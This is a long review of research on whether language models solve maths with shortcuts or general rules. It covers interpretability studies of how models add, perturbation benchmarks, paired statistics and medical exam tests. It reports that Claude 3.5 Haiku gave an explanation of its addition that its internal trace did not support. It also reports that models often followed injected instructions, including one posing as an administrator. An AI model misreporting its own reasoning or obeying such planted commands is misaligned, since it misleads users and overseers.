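A model that has learned a general rule should stay accurate as problems move further from its training data. If training has only widened the range of problems the model can handle, it should improve just beyond the old range and fail again a little further out. Most of the evidence fits the second pattern. Training in OMEGA helped more with the next level of complexity than with later ones, and training on distractors did little for longer problems. The distinction isn't strict, though. The iGSM experiments suggest that a varied enough training range can make a fairly general rule the easiest one to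 learn.

### From small models to large ones

Zhao and colleagues argue that model size doesn't change their conclusion. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and saw the same pattern in all of them. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter puzzles. Both solved every puzzle of the trained kind, but on new combinations Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. Both also failed almost completely when a puzzle had one or three operations instead of two.

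This is weaker evidence about large models than it seems. The fine-tuning used about three million examples of a single narrow task, which may have overridden any ability the models had to follow instructions. Llama's 8.5% is also far more than coincidence would produce, so the model did sometimes carry out the requested operation.

The other studies do not establish whether their findings hold for larger models. Ye and colleagues decline to claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. Yang and colleagues ran their training experiments only on a model with 1 billion parameters, and Lai and colleagues did not test large models or large reasoning models.

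Sun and colleagues gave their templates to four reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Accuracy fell from near 100% on the simplest problems towards zero on the most complex. On matrix problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, calculation fell from about 65% of its chain of thought at the lowest complexity level to under 40% at the highest, while the share spent guessing the answer rose. Most of its calculations were correct. The model looks as if it tends to guess when the work gets long, but without the training data nobody can tell whether this is a learned shortcut.

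Shortcuts probably arise in large models the same way they do in small ones. If the training data fit both a narrow rule and a general one, a model of any size may learn the narrow one. This could happen at a very different rate in large models, because their training data are varied enough to rule out many narrow rules. For a fair comparison, researchers could define F1 and F2 in the prompt and ask a large model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the puzzles to combine them.

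## How models compute sums inside

A model's answers don't show which rule produced them, however many are right. For example, a model could correctly answer all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by using a stored table of answers, the column method taught in schools or a mixture of rough rules. Testing larger numbers would expose the table, but might not distinguish the other two methods.

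A language model processes text in layers, each containing thousands of neurons, units that each turn the layer's input into a single number called an activation. To learn how a model computes sums, researchers look for neurons that are active only for certain sums, then switch them off or alter their activations and see how the answer changes. The second step matters because a neuron can be active during a calculation without affecting the result.

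In a typical experiment, the model completes "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, while researchers replace one component's activation with the value it had for "21 + 17 =". If this makes 158 less probable or 38 more probable, that component plays a part in the calculation. In these experiments, the model has to answer without writing any steps.

### Many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports such experiments on four open-weight models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each problem had two whole numbers and one of the four basic operations.

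In Llama3-8B, a small set of components accounts for nearly all of the model's arithmetic performance. When all other components were fixed at their average activations, this set kept 96% of the model's performance, averaged across the operations. Performance here means how high the model scores the correct answer relative to its top-scoring answer, rather than accuracy, and it was measured only on problems that the model normally solves. In the later layers, where the answer forms, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for each operation.

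Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, when the result has a 6 in the tens place, or when the two numbers are equal. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns. Each matching neuron raises the probability of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the most probable answer.

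The team used a program to sort the neurons by type of rule, and 91% fitted at least one type. The matching was fairly loose, since a neuron could qualify with a 60% overlap between the problems that activated it most and those the rule covers. Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When the team disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy did not drop to zero, partly because each problem fits several rules and the neurons for the other rules still pushed the model towards the right answer. Disabling neurons from several rules that fit a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from unrelated rules.

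Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or stored answers. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the heuristics appeared early and accumulated gradually. At every stage, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The team found no sign that the model had first used a different method or later replaced the heuristics with a general one.

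### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a second network that approximately reproduces the model's activity using units, called features, that are easier to interpret. From the connections between features, the team can form hypotheses about how the model reaches an answer, then test them by altering the original model.

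For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- The first estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The second finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had memorised the addition table for single digits.

Together, the estimate and the last digit give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. In this simplified picture, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, while 89 would lead to 85.

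When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace for this longer prompt showed the same features as before and no sign of this procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add. The explanation is therefore poor evidence of how the model adds, although the trace is incomplete and can't rule out that the model also does something like carrying.

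The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In one citation, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determines the last digit. Since the feature works in such different settings, it doesn't depend on the wording of arithmetic exercises, unlike a typical shortcut.

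These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

### Numbers as positions on a dial

A third account describes addition in terms of waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate a model's internal representation of a number a with nine values: a itself, and

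cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial that returns to its starting point after T steps. To add 36 and 59 on the ten-step dial, the hand starts at 6 and moves 9 steps to 5, the last digit of the sum. The same addition on the hundred-step dial gives 95. The two-step dial shows that the sum is odd, and the five-step dial shows that it is a multiple of 5. The value a itself, which grows steadily, separates numbers that share a position on every dial, such as 95 and 195. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a helix because it circles and rises at the same time.

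To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the first number changed, then inserted internal values for the original number. Inserting the actual values raised the score for the original answer by 8.34. Inserting values computed from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while values from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the helix's success is not due only to the formula's flexibility. Removing the helix from the model's internal values hurt addition about as much as removing the values altogether.

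How the models turn the dials is less clear. The identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

would let a model compute the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this, but they could not find the calculation itself. The helix also explained less of Llama3.1-8B's behaviour than of the other models', and it was a poorer description of the numbers in other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

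Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this procedure as an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of a larger collection of rules. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it may come from describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 responds to one position on the ten-step dial, and one that responds to a range of results could be responding to a slower wave. Claude's two paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size, fit the same pattern.

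Models can learn different methods for addition. *Convergent Evolution (2026)* reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers are split into tokens determines whether periodic representations appear. If each number is a single token, several strategies work, and which representation a model learns depends partly on chance and on the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation among their networks.

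### Where the rules stop agreeing with arithmetic

A collection of partial rules is a shortcut only if it gives wrong answers for some inputs. If Claude's estimate were always close enough and its table of last digits had no errors, it would add perfectly without ever carrying, and its method would be an unusual algorithm rather than a shortcut. The useful evidence is therefore about which inputs the rules get wrong.

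One possible limit is the size of the numbers. On sums of numbers up to 99, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured 80.5% accuracy for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. With numbers up to 300, Nikankin and colleagues measured 23% for GPT-J and 30% for Pythia-6.9B. Some of this difference comes from the prompts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions that improved the results considerably. But they also found that all three of their models were less accurate with larger numbers, and that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. The newer Llama models show little decline. Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0% with numbers up to 99, and Llama3-8B scored 97% with numbers up to 300.

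Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more relevant neurons on average, so a lack of relevant rules was apparently not the cause. However, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Other work links errors to imprecise wave-like representations. According to *Close enough? (2026)*, Štefánik and colleagues could predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how closely its internal representation of the answer follows a sine wave.

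Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B fail on some sums because they look only one column ahead for carries. The models write numbers one digit at a time from left to right, but carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 because the ones column carries into the tens and the tens column then carries into the hundreds. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so that column carries only if the ones column does. A model that looks only at the tens column can't determine whether the first digit should be 3 or 4.

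They tested this with five sets of 100 sums.

| Example | Sum of the tens digits | Is looking one column ahead enough? | First digit of the models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | yes | usually right |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | yes | usually right |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | yes | usually right |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | no | often wrong |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | no | often wrong |

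The last row is the strongest evidence for the proposed rule. Its sum needs no carrying, so it should be among the easiest for a model that uses the column method. The models struggled with it, as the rule predicts, and neither larger numbers nor extra steps can explain why.

The models' overall accuracy fits the rule less well than Baeumel and colleagues claim. They predict that a model using the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6% to 98.0%. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so the model would have to guess 10% of the time and would be right about 95% of the time overall. Gemma, at 98.0%, made only 2 errors in 100 sums. Even if all its errors were on pairs that add up to 9, it got about 80% of those right, which is better than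 guessing, so it may make some use of the ones column.

The rule becomes less reliable as more numbers are added, because the ones column can then carry more. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28. The ones column can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the tens column may carry 2 or 3, and the first digit may be 8 or 9. With random digits, looking one column ahead leaves the first digit uncertain in 10% of sums of two numbers, 30% of sums of four and 90% of sums of eleven. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as they added more numbers, and they report a close match with the rule's predictions. They conclude that Llama-3-8B has the same limit, but this is less clear, because the model writes three digits as one token and its internal values contain information about all three.

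Looking one column ahead is therefore a shortcut. It should matter less when a model can write out its working, because it can then add the columns from right to left before stating the answer. For example, Gemma2-9B's written equations on the GSM-Symbolic problems were nearly all correct.

### From single sums to whole solutions

A word problem also requires choosing a method, and the clearest errors on MATH-Perturb came from choosing the wrong one. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal activity reflects the method it is using. They define an approach as a reusable way of solving problems, such as listing all the cases or isolating an unknown. Two problems can share an approach without sharing a topic, or the reverse.

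Researchers had eight open-weight models solve 3,800 problems from five collections, including GSM8K and MATH. They ran each solution back through the model that wrote it and recorded how active each component was and how strongly its parameters affected the probability of the text. A program then grouped solutions with similar records, without using information about their topics.

On the two collections of competition problems, only 1 of 86 groups drew more than 70% of its solutions from a single topic. When the program grouped solutions by their wording instead, it mostly recovered the topics. The language models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether at least four of five typical solutions from a group shared a specific approach. Claude found a shared approach in 82% of the groups and GPT in 77%, compared with 6% and 11% for sets of five solutions taken at random from other groups.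 However, random sets are a weak baseline, and the groups based on wording were compared only by topic, so they might also have looked coherent to the judges.

Goudarzi and colleagues also showed that their groups were more compact than random ones in every case. This is weak support, because the grouping method favors compact groups and would produce groups more compact than random ones even from data with no real structure.

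Their most relevant test used 50 problems, each in several versions. Some versions asked for a particular approach, while others only reworded the problem. For 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, asking for different approaches produced solutions in different groups. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the reworded versions stayed in the original's group, compared with 48% in Mistral-7B.

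These two measures are not directly comparable, because a problem counts as shifted if any two of its approaches land in different groups, while the rewording test counts each rewording separately. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 72% of the rewordings stayed in the same group. If the two rewordings of a problem move independently, at least one will leave the group in about 48% of problems (1 − 0.72²). The comparable figure for changed approaches is 64%, so the approach matters more than the wording in this model, but not by a wide margin.

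Asking the model for a different approach also changes the solution it writes, and the records cover its activity over that text. The records could therefore reflect the written steps as much as any earlier choice of method. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the components behind each approach. They also did not test edited problems. If an edit changed the method a problem called for and the model's solution stayed in the original's group, that would suggest the model had kept the old approach.

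## How to build a test that isolates a shortcut

Most of the tests described so far leave more than one possible explanation for a fall in accuracy. Designers can rule out many of these by starting from one suspected shortcut and changing only the feature that triggers it. The procedure has seven steps, and published studies have had problems with each.

### From a suspected shortcut to a pair of problems

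The designer first states the shortcut as a rule that predicts particular wrong answers, such as "the model subtracts whenever it sees the word 'left'." A rule like "the model matches patterns" is too vague because it fits almost any mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models copy solution steps from similar training problems, but they could not use this to predict which wrong answers to look for. Baeumel and colleagues had a precise rule about carrying, so they could predict that models would have trouble with 256 + 142, even though that sum needs no carrying.

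The next step is to choose a change that breaks only the shortcut. For a shortcut based on the word "left", changing one verb is enough.

| Version | Problem | Correct answer | Shortcut's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana put 9 plums in the kitchen and 4 in the hall. How many plums is that? | 13 | rule does not apply |
| Test edit | Ana left 9 plums in the kitchen and 4 in the hall. How many plums is that? | 13 | 5 |
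| Control edit | Ana kept 9 plums in the kitchen and 4 in the hall. How many plums is that? | 13 | rule does not apply |

The test edit leaves the numbers, length and calculation unchanged, so none of them can explain an error on it. Długosz and colleagues found that the new numbers in GSM-Symbolic were also larger than the originals, so number size could explain errors there.

The model also has to answer each changed problem and its original. Munjal and colleagues compared the hard edits of MATH-Perturb with an easier set of problems instead of with their originals. Williamson and colleagues did pair each problem with its original, but they rewrote only problems the model had failed, so the model's score could not fall.

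People who haven't seen the answer key should then solve both versions of each pair. This would have caught the rewording about signed books in MathRobust-LV, which changed the correct answer but not the key. The distractors in GSM-NoOp are harder to judge. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the 2026 replication, most of the new distractors failed the audit even though the language model that wrote them was told to avoid ambiguity. Huang and colleagues had a second person check every answer in MATH-Perturb, then reread each problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the key. Rereading those problems is an efficient way to find errors in the key, but it misses any mistake that o1-mini also makes.

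A control edit of the same size shows whether the suspected feature matters. If "kept" lowers accuracy as much as "left" does, the model is sensitive to rewording in general. The simple edits in MATH-Perturb are such a control, but they match the hard edits only in the amount of rewording, not in difficulty. Another control could use problems that need the same new method but don't resemble a familiar problem. If a model did better on those, the resemblance probably caused some of its errors.

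*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a design for detecting changes in how a model tends to behave, describes two more controls. One compares two samples of answers from the same model, where no true difference exists. The other uses cases with a known difference. In a shortcut test, researchers could ask every original problem twice to see how many answers change even though the problem is the same. They could also test a small model trained to subtract whenever a problem contains the word "left". If the test doesn't detect that model's shortcut, a good score from another model is only weak evidence that it doesn't use one.

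### Rules for scoring

Scoring rules can create or hide a difference in performance, so test designers should choose them before seeing any answers. For example, Qwen3-14B's score dropped more than twice as much on the hard edits under one of Munjal and colleagues' grading programs as under the other.

A test should record refusals separately. When a problem has an answer, a refusal fails the user but isn't evidence of a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused many of Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems. Results for such a model would be clearer if they gave the share of refusals alongside the accuracy on pairs where the model attempted both versions. When a problem has no answer, a refusal should count as correct only if it identifies the flaw. The test also needs matching problems without the flaw, to measure how often the model refuses by mistake.

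Truncated answers can bias a comparison because models often write more on changed problems and so reach the length limit more often. When Golikov and colleagues put several problems in one prompt, they allowed 128,000 tokens and reported how often models reached this limit with the fewest and the most problems, so readers can judge how much of a decline the limit might explain. Researchers can also calculate the result twice, once counting truncated answers as wrong and once leaving out the pairs that contain them.

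Whether to allow tools depends on the purpose of the test. MATH-Perturb bans running code, which suits a test of whether a model picks the right method, but results under that ban would be a poor guide to the performance of a product that can run code. Either way, both versions of a problem need the same rule. Tools can also help rule out arithmetic mistakes as an explanation for failure, as when Długosz and colleagues let a computer do the arithmetic.

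A program that extracts answers from responses can mark a correct answer wrong. Both *GSM-Symbolic* and its replication took the last number in a response as the answer. A model that ended its solution to the kiwi problem with "190 kiwis, including the 5 small ones" would be right, but the program would extract 5. This mistake can only happen when the distractor is present, so it would look as if the distractor had misled the model. It is probably rare when the solved examples in the prompt end with a fixed phrase and a number.

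### Testing the difference

Suppose a model answers 200 pairs with these results.

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 120 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 12 | 38 |

Its accuracy falls from 75% to 66%, or 9 percentage points. In 158 pairs the result is the same for both versions, so these pairs give no evidence about whether the edit helps or hurts. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If the edit had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go in either direction, and we would expect about 21 each way. With b pairs that go from right to wrong and c that go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

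(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7.

Chance alone would produce a value this large in about one in 180 such tests (p ≈ 0.0055). The standard error of the fall is about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 3 to 15 points. If we ignored the pairing and treated 75% and 66% as scores on separate sets of problems, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the p-value about 0.05. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using question-by-question differences to compare two models because pairing also reduces the standard error in that case.

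Scoring choices can overturn such a result. If 12 of the 30 new errors were truncated answers and we left those pairs out, the statistic would be (18 − 12)² / (18 + 12) = 1.2, with a p-value of about 0.27.

The formula is a poor approximation when few pairs change. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, switches to exact binomial probabilities when fewer than 25 pairs change. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) report in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that exact methods are too conservative and that the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, performs well. The choice hardly matters for the 42 pairs here, since the exact p-value is 0.008 and the mid-p value is 0.005.

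Some of a model's answers change when the same question is repeated. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Each version of a question then has a fraction of correct answers instead of a single right or wrong result, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Researchers can instead use a sign-flip test, which *evalci* also includes. The test takes the difference within each pair, randomly reverses the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the average is as large as the one observed.

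All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs were ten versions each of 20 problems, and results for versions of the same problem had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The standard error would rise from 3.2 to about 6.1 points, and a fall of 9 points would no longer be significant. The usual remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole problems, with all their versions, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* did. A mixed-effects model, which Długosz and colleagues used, also accounts for the grouping. The original analysis of GSM-Symbolic made a different error by treating the scores on the original problems as exact.

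A claim that an edit has no effect needs its own test, because a small study can miss a real difference. The designer can decide beforehand that a difference of less than 3 points is too small to matter, then require the whole confidence interval to lie within 3 points of zero. If 10% of pairs change, half in each direction, this takes about 430 pairs. The replication's 117 audited problems were far too few to support such a claim.

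A significant drop in accuracy shows that the edit hurt the model's performance but does not show why. To find the cause, the designer has to compare the new errors with the predicted wrong answers. If 24 of the 30 new errors came from subtracting, and the control edit produced hardly any such errors, the evidence for the shortcut would be strong. If the 30 wrong answers had nothing in common, the model would have some other problem.

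### Changes that should and should not affect the answer

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning with Language Models*, developed a way to measure what a model's answer depends on without first specifying a shortcut. They split a word problem into its numbers N and its text T, and split the text into the operations it calls for, O, and the remaining wording, S. The operations and numbers together determine the correct result G. A model's answer R should change only when a change to the numbers or text changes G.

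They give these definitions for the numbers:

Total effect = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn from all allowed numbers

Direct effect = E[δ(P, P′)], with n′ drawn only from numbers that leave G unchanged

P is the model's probability distribution over possible answers to the original problem. P′ is P(R | T, do(N = n′)), the distribution after the researchers set the numbers to n′ and leave the text unchanged. In the simpler of two versions, δ is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many such changes. The effects of the text are defined similarly, and the researchers measure the direct effect of wording by replacing the text with another that calls for the same operations. The table gives shortened versions of the published examples.

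| Effect | First problem | Second problem | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, total | 35 candies shared among 5 friends (7 each) | 87 candies shared among 29 friends (3 each) | yes |
| Numbers, direct | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each (130) | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each (130) | no |
| Text, total | Sean's 23 whistles are 6 more than Charles has (17) | Jovana adds 6 pounds of shells to 23 (29) | yes |
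| Wording, direct | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts (102) | A ride at 6 tickets each for 17 friends (102) | no |

A perfect solver would have total effects close to 1 and direct effects of 0. A model that always answers 10 also has a direct effect of 0, and one that guesses at random has a total effect near 1, so the gap between the two effects is more informative than either alone. Stolfo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the operations, because changing an operation always changes some of the wording, so they compared the two text effects instead.

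The test covered thirteen GPT models from 2023 or earlier, which had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX changed their answers almost as often when the new numbers left the correct answer the same as when they changed it. Davinci-003, the strongest version of GPT-3, did much better on problems with two numbers, where it changed its answer in only 17% of the cases in which the correct answer stayed the same. On problems with three numbers, it did so in 87% of such cases.

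This jump is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems. If the model gave the same answer in only 13% of pairs, it was right on both problems in at most 13% of them, so its accuracy was probably no higher than about 36% (0.36² ≈ 0.13). A model this inaccurate will often change its answer, whatever the cause of its mistakes. A high direct effect therefore shows that the model is unreliable, but researchers have to examine the wrong answers to tell whether a shortcut caused them.

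Stolfo and colleagues also removed the questions from the problems, as Patel and colleagues had done. The total and direct effects were then about equal, as they would be if the models were guessing. The models' better results on full problems therefore did not come only from patterns in the stories.

### A worked design with seven kinds of change

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied many of these steps on a larger scale. The test starts from the original versions of the 100 GSM8K problems used to build GSM-Symbolic. A language model generated seven kinds of variants. Six keep the correct answer: rewording, typing errors, a new layout, irrelevant sentences, extra background on the topic, and instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable.

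Every kind has five levels. For the first five kinds, the level depends on how much the text actually changed, whatever level Golsefid had requested. The measure is

change = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of characters that match between the two texts and T is the total number of characters in both. Adding a 60-character sentence to a 100-character problem gives 1 − 200/260, or about 0.23. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a command that claims to come from an administrator. The levels of the unanswerable problems are simply five types of flaw: missing information, fabricated evidence, a value nobody can know yet, an invented entity and an impossible premise.

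Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates, which left 4,473 tests. A program checked that the important quantities were still present, and language models did most of the other checks, such as whether an added sentence was irrelevant.

Golsefid measured each model's baseline by asking it the 100 original problems three times. A model's collapse point is the lowest level at which its accuracy is below 80% of its baseline. This threshold is 78.4% for o4-mini, which has a baseline of 98.0%, and 57.8% for Phi-4-mini, which has a baseline of 72.3%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, weighted so that heavily changed problems count more. Collapse points are in brackets, and models without one never collapsed.

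| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (2) |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (1) | 72.9 |
| Extra background | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (3) | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 (5) | 74.0 (5) | 69.2 (2) | 56.1 (4) |
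| No answer | 69.5 (3) | 66.2 (3) | 70.9 (3) | 76.8 (5) |

The two strongest models handled the first five kinds of change well. All four did much worse with conflicting instructions and unanswerable problems. Results on the unanswerable problems depended heavily on the flaw. The models recognised 92% to 95% of problems with missing information, 78% to 90% of those with fabricated evidence, 36% to 74% of those with unknowable values and 33% to 67% of those with invented entities. The three stronger models recognised only 7% or 8% of problems with impossible premises, while Phi-4-mini recognised 47%.

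The prompt for these problems included a warning not to invent an answer if a premise was false or information was missing. This may explain why the models did so much better on problems with missing information than the models Fan and colleagues tested without such a warning. The warning did not prevent the failures on impossible premises.

Neither shared weakness is likely to be a mathematical shortcut. A model that follows instructions from a fake administrator may be able to compute the right answer and fail only at judging which instructions to follow. An impossible story can also contain a clear calculation, and some people would solve it as harmless fiction. The weakest model flagged more impossible premises than any other model, which fits this reading but could have other explanations.

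Human checks would help settle this, but Golsefid leaves them to future work. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses to unanswerable problems and was also one of the four models under test, so it may have favoured responses like its own. As in the audit of the GSM-NoOp distractors, the checking model may also share a misreading with the model that wrote the problems. Wrong answer keys can't be common among the first five kinds of change, since o4-mini's answers matched the key on nearly all of those problems. The unanswerable problems have no numerical key, so they can't be checked this way. If people checked a random sample of 100 tests and found no faults, the true share of faulty tests would probably be below 3%.

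Golsefid also gives no error bars, so the collapse points look more precise than they are. The 600 tests with conflicting instructions come to about 120 per level if evenly spread, which puts the standard error at each level at roughly 3 to 5 points, before allowing for tests that share seed problems. A model near its threshold could cross it by chance. The threshold for unanswerable problems depends on how well a model solves ordinary problems, which is a different skill, so the weakest model gets the easiest target.

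The baseline may not match the changed problems either. Phi-4-mini scored higher with extra background than without it, perhaps because more variants of the easy problems passed the checks. Comparisons between models are also flawed because Phi-4-mini was told to write out its steps, while the other models were told to give only the final number in a fixed format. GPT-4o-mini wrote out its steps anyway, but o4-mini and Gemini returned only the answer.

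### Fresh and hidden problems

Golsefid has published the full set of tests, so other researchers can check them, but developers can also train future models on them. If a model has memorised only the original problem, its drop in score on the edited version will look too large, and the test can miss a real weakness if the model has memorised both versions. Both should therefore be new. Putting new numbers into a published template only partly solves the problem, because a model can learn the template.

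If a test stays secret forever, outsiders can't check it for faults, as with GSM-NoOp. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a sample of pairs, let outside reviewers inspect the hidden pairs, release everything on a fixed date, and then replace the problems with new ones. GSM1k and SOOHAK both hide their problems for a limited time.

The table compares the main tests and gives the most important rival explanation that each leaves open.

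| Test | What it changes | What it holds fixed | Rival explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Story, question or unknown quantity | School-level arithmetic | Some versions are harder |
| GSM-Symbolic | Names and numbers | Wording and solution steps | Larger numbers, and chance with only 100 originals |
| GSM-IC | Adds an irrelevant sentence | Original text and answer | Lucky successes among the selected originals |
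| GSM-NoOp | Adds a remark that seems relevant | Intended calculation | Ambiguous remarks |
| GSM-DC | Number of distractors | Chain of quantities leading to the answer | Longer text in an unfamiliar format |
| GSM1k | The whole problem | Style, number of steps and size of answers | Training on similar problems, with no test items memorised |
| MATH-Perturb, hard edits | Required method | Most of the wording | More difficult mathematics |
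| Robust Reasoning Benchmark | Arrangement of the text | Mathematics and answer | Failure to decode the text, refusals and truncated answers |
| MathRobust-LV | Story and phrasing | Numbers and intended method | Faulty rewordings |
| SOOHAK refusal set | Whether the problem has an answer | Research-level mathematics, without matched pairs | Failure to notice a difficult flaw |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Numbers or text | The other of the two and, for direct effects, the result | Ordinary calculation errors |
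| Golsefid | Seven features, at five levels each | The 100 seed problems | Errors by the language models that check and grade |

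## What the results mean for medicine and other high-stakes uses

A wrong answer to a school problem harms nobody, but a wrong drug dose can. The argument for caution about high-stakes uses has four steps:

1. Where people can check the answers, they find that models sometimes use shortcuts.
2. In everyday use, a model will meet cases unlike those in its training data and tests.
3. Its mistakes on such cases read as fluently as its correct answers, so users may miss them.
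4. A score on familiar test cases therefore overstates how reliable the model will be.

The evidence that language models use shortcuts in mathematics is strongest for small and older models, but medicine may offer more opportunities for shortcuts. A patient's record often leaves the answer uncertain, unlike a well-posed mathematics problem. An incidental clue, such as the ink marks around skin lesions that D'Amour and colleagues described, can then improve a model's score.

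### An exam with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked directly for shortcuts in medical reasoning. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions and wrote out their reasoning. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

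| Model | Original | Changed | Fall (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The article's text assigns three of these drops to the wrong models, but its table is consistent. Its confidence intervals seem to come from a different set of 74 questions, since all their limits are multiples of 1/74. Chance can't explain the four largest drops. DeepSeek-R1 answered only six fewer questions correctly, a drop that would be significant in an exact McNemar test only if no answer went from wrong to right.

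Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the new option is unusual, and it makes the task harder because the solver has to reject all the other options instead of just finding the best one.

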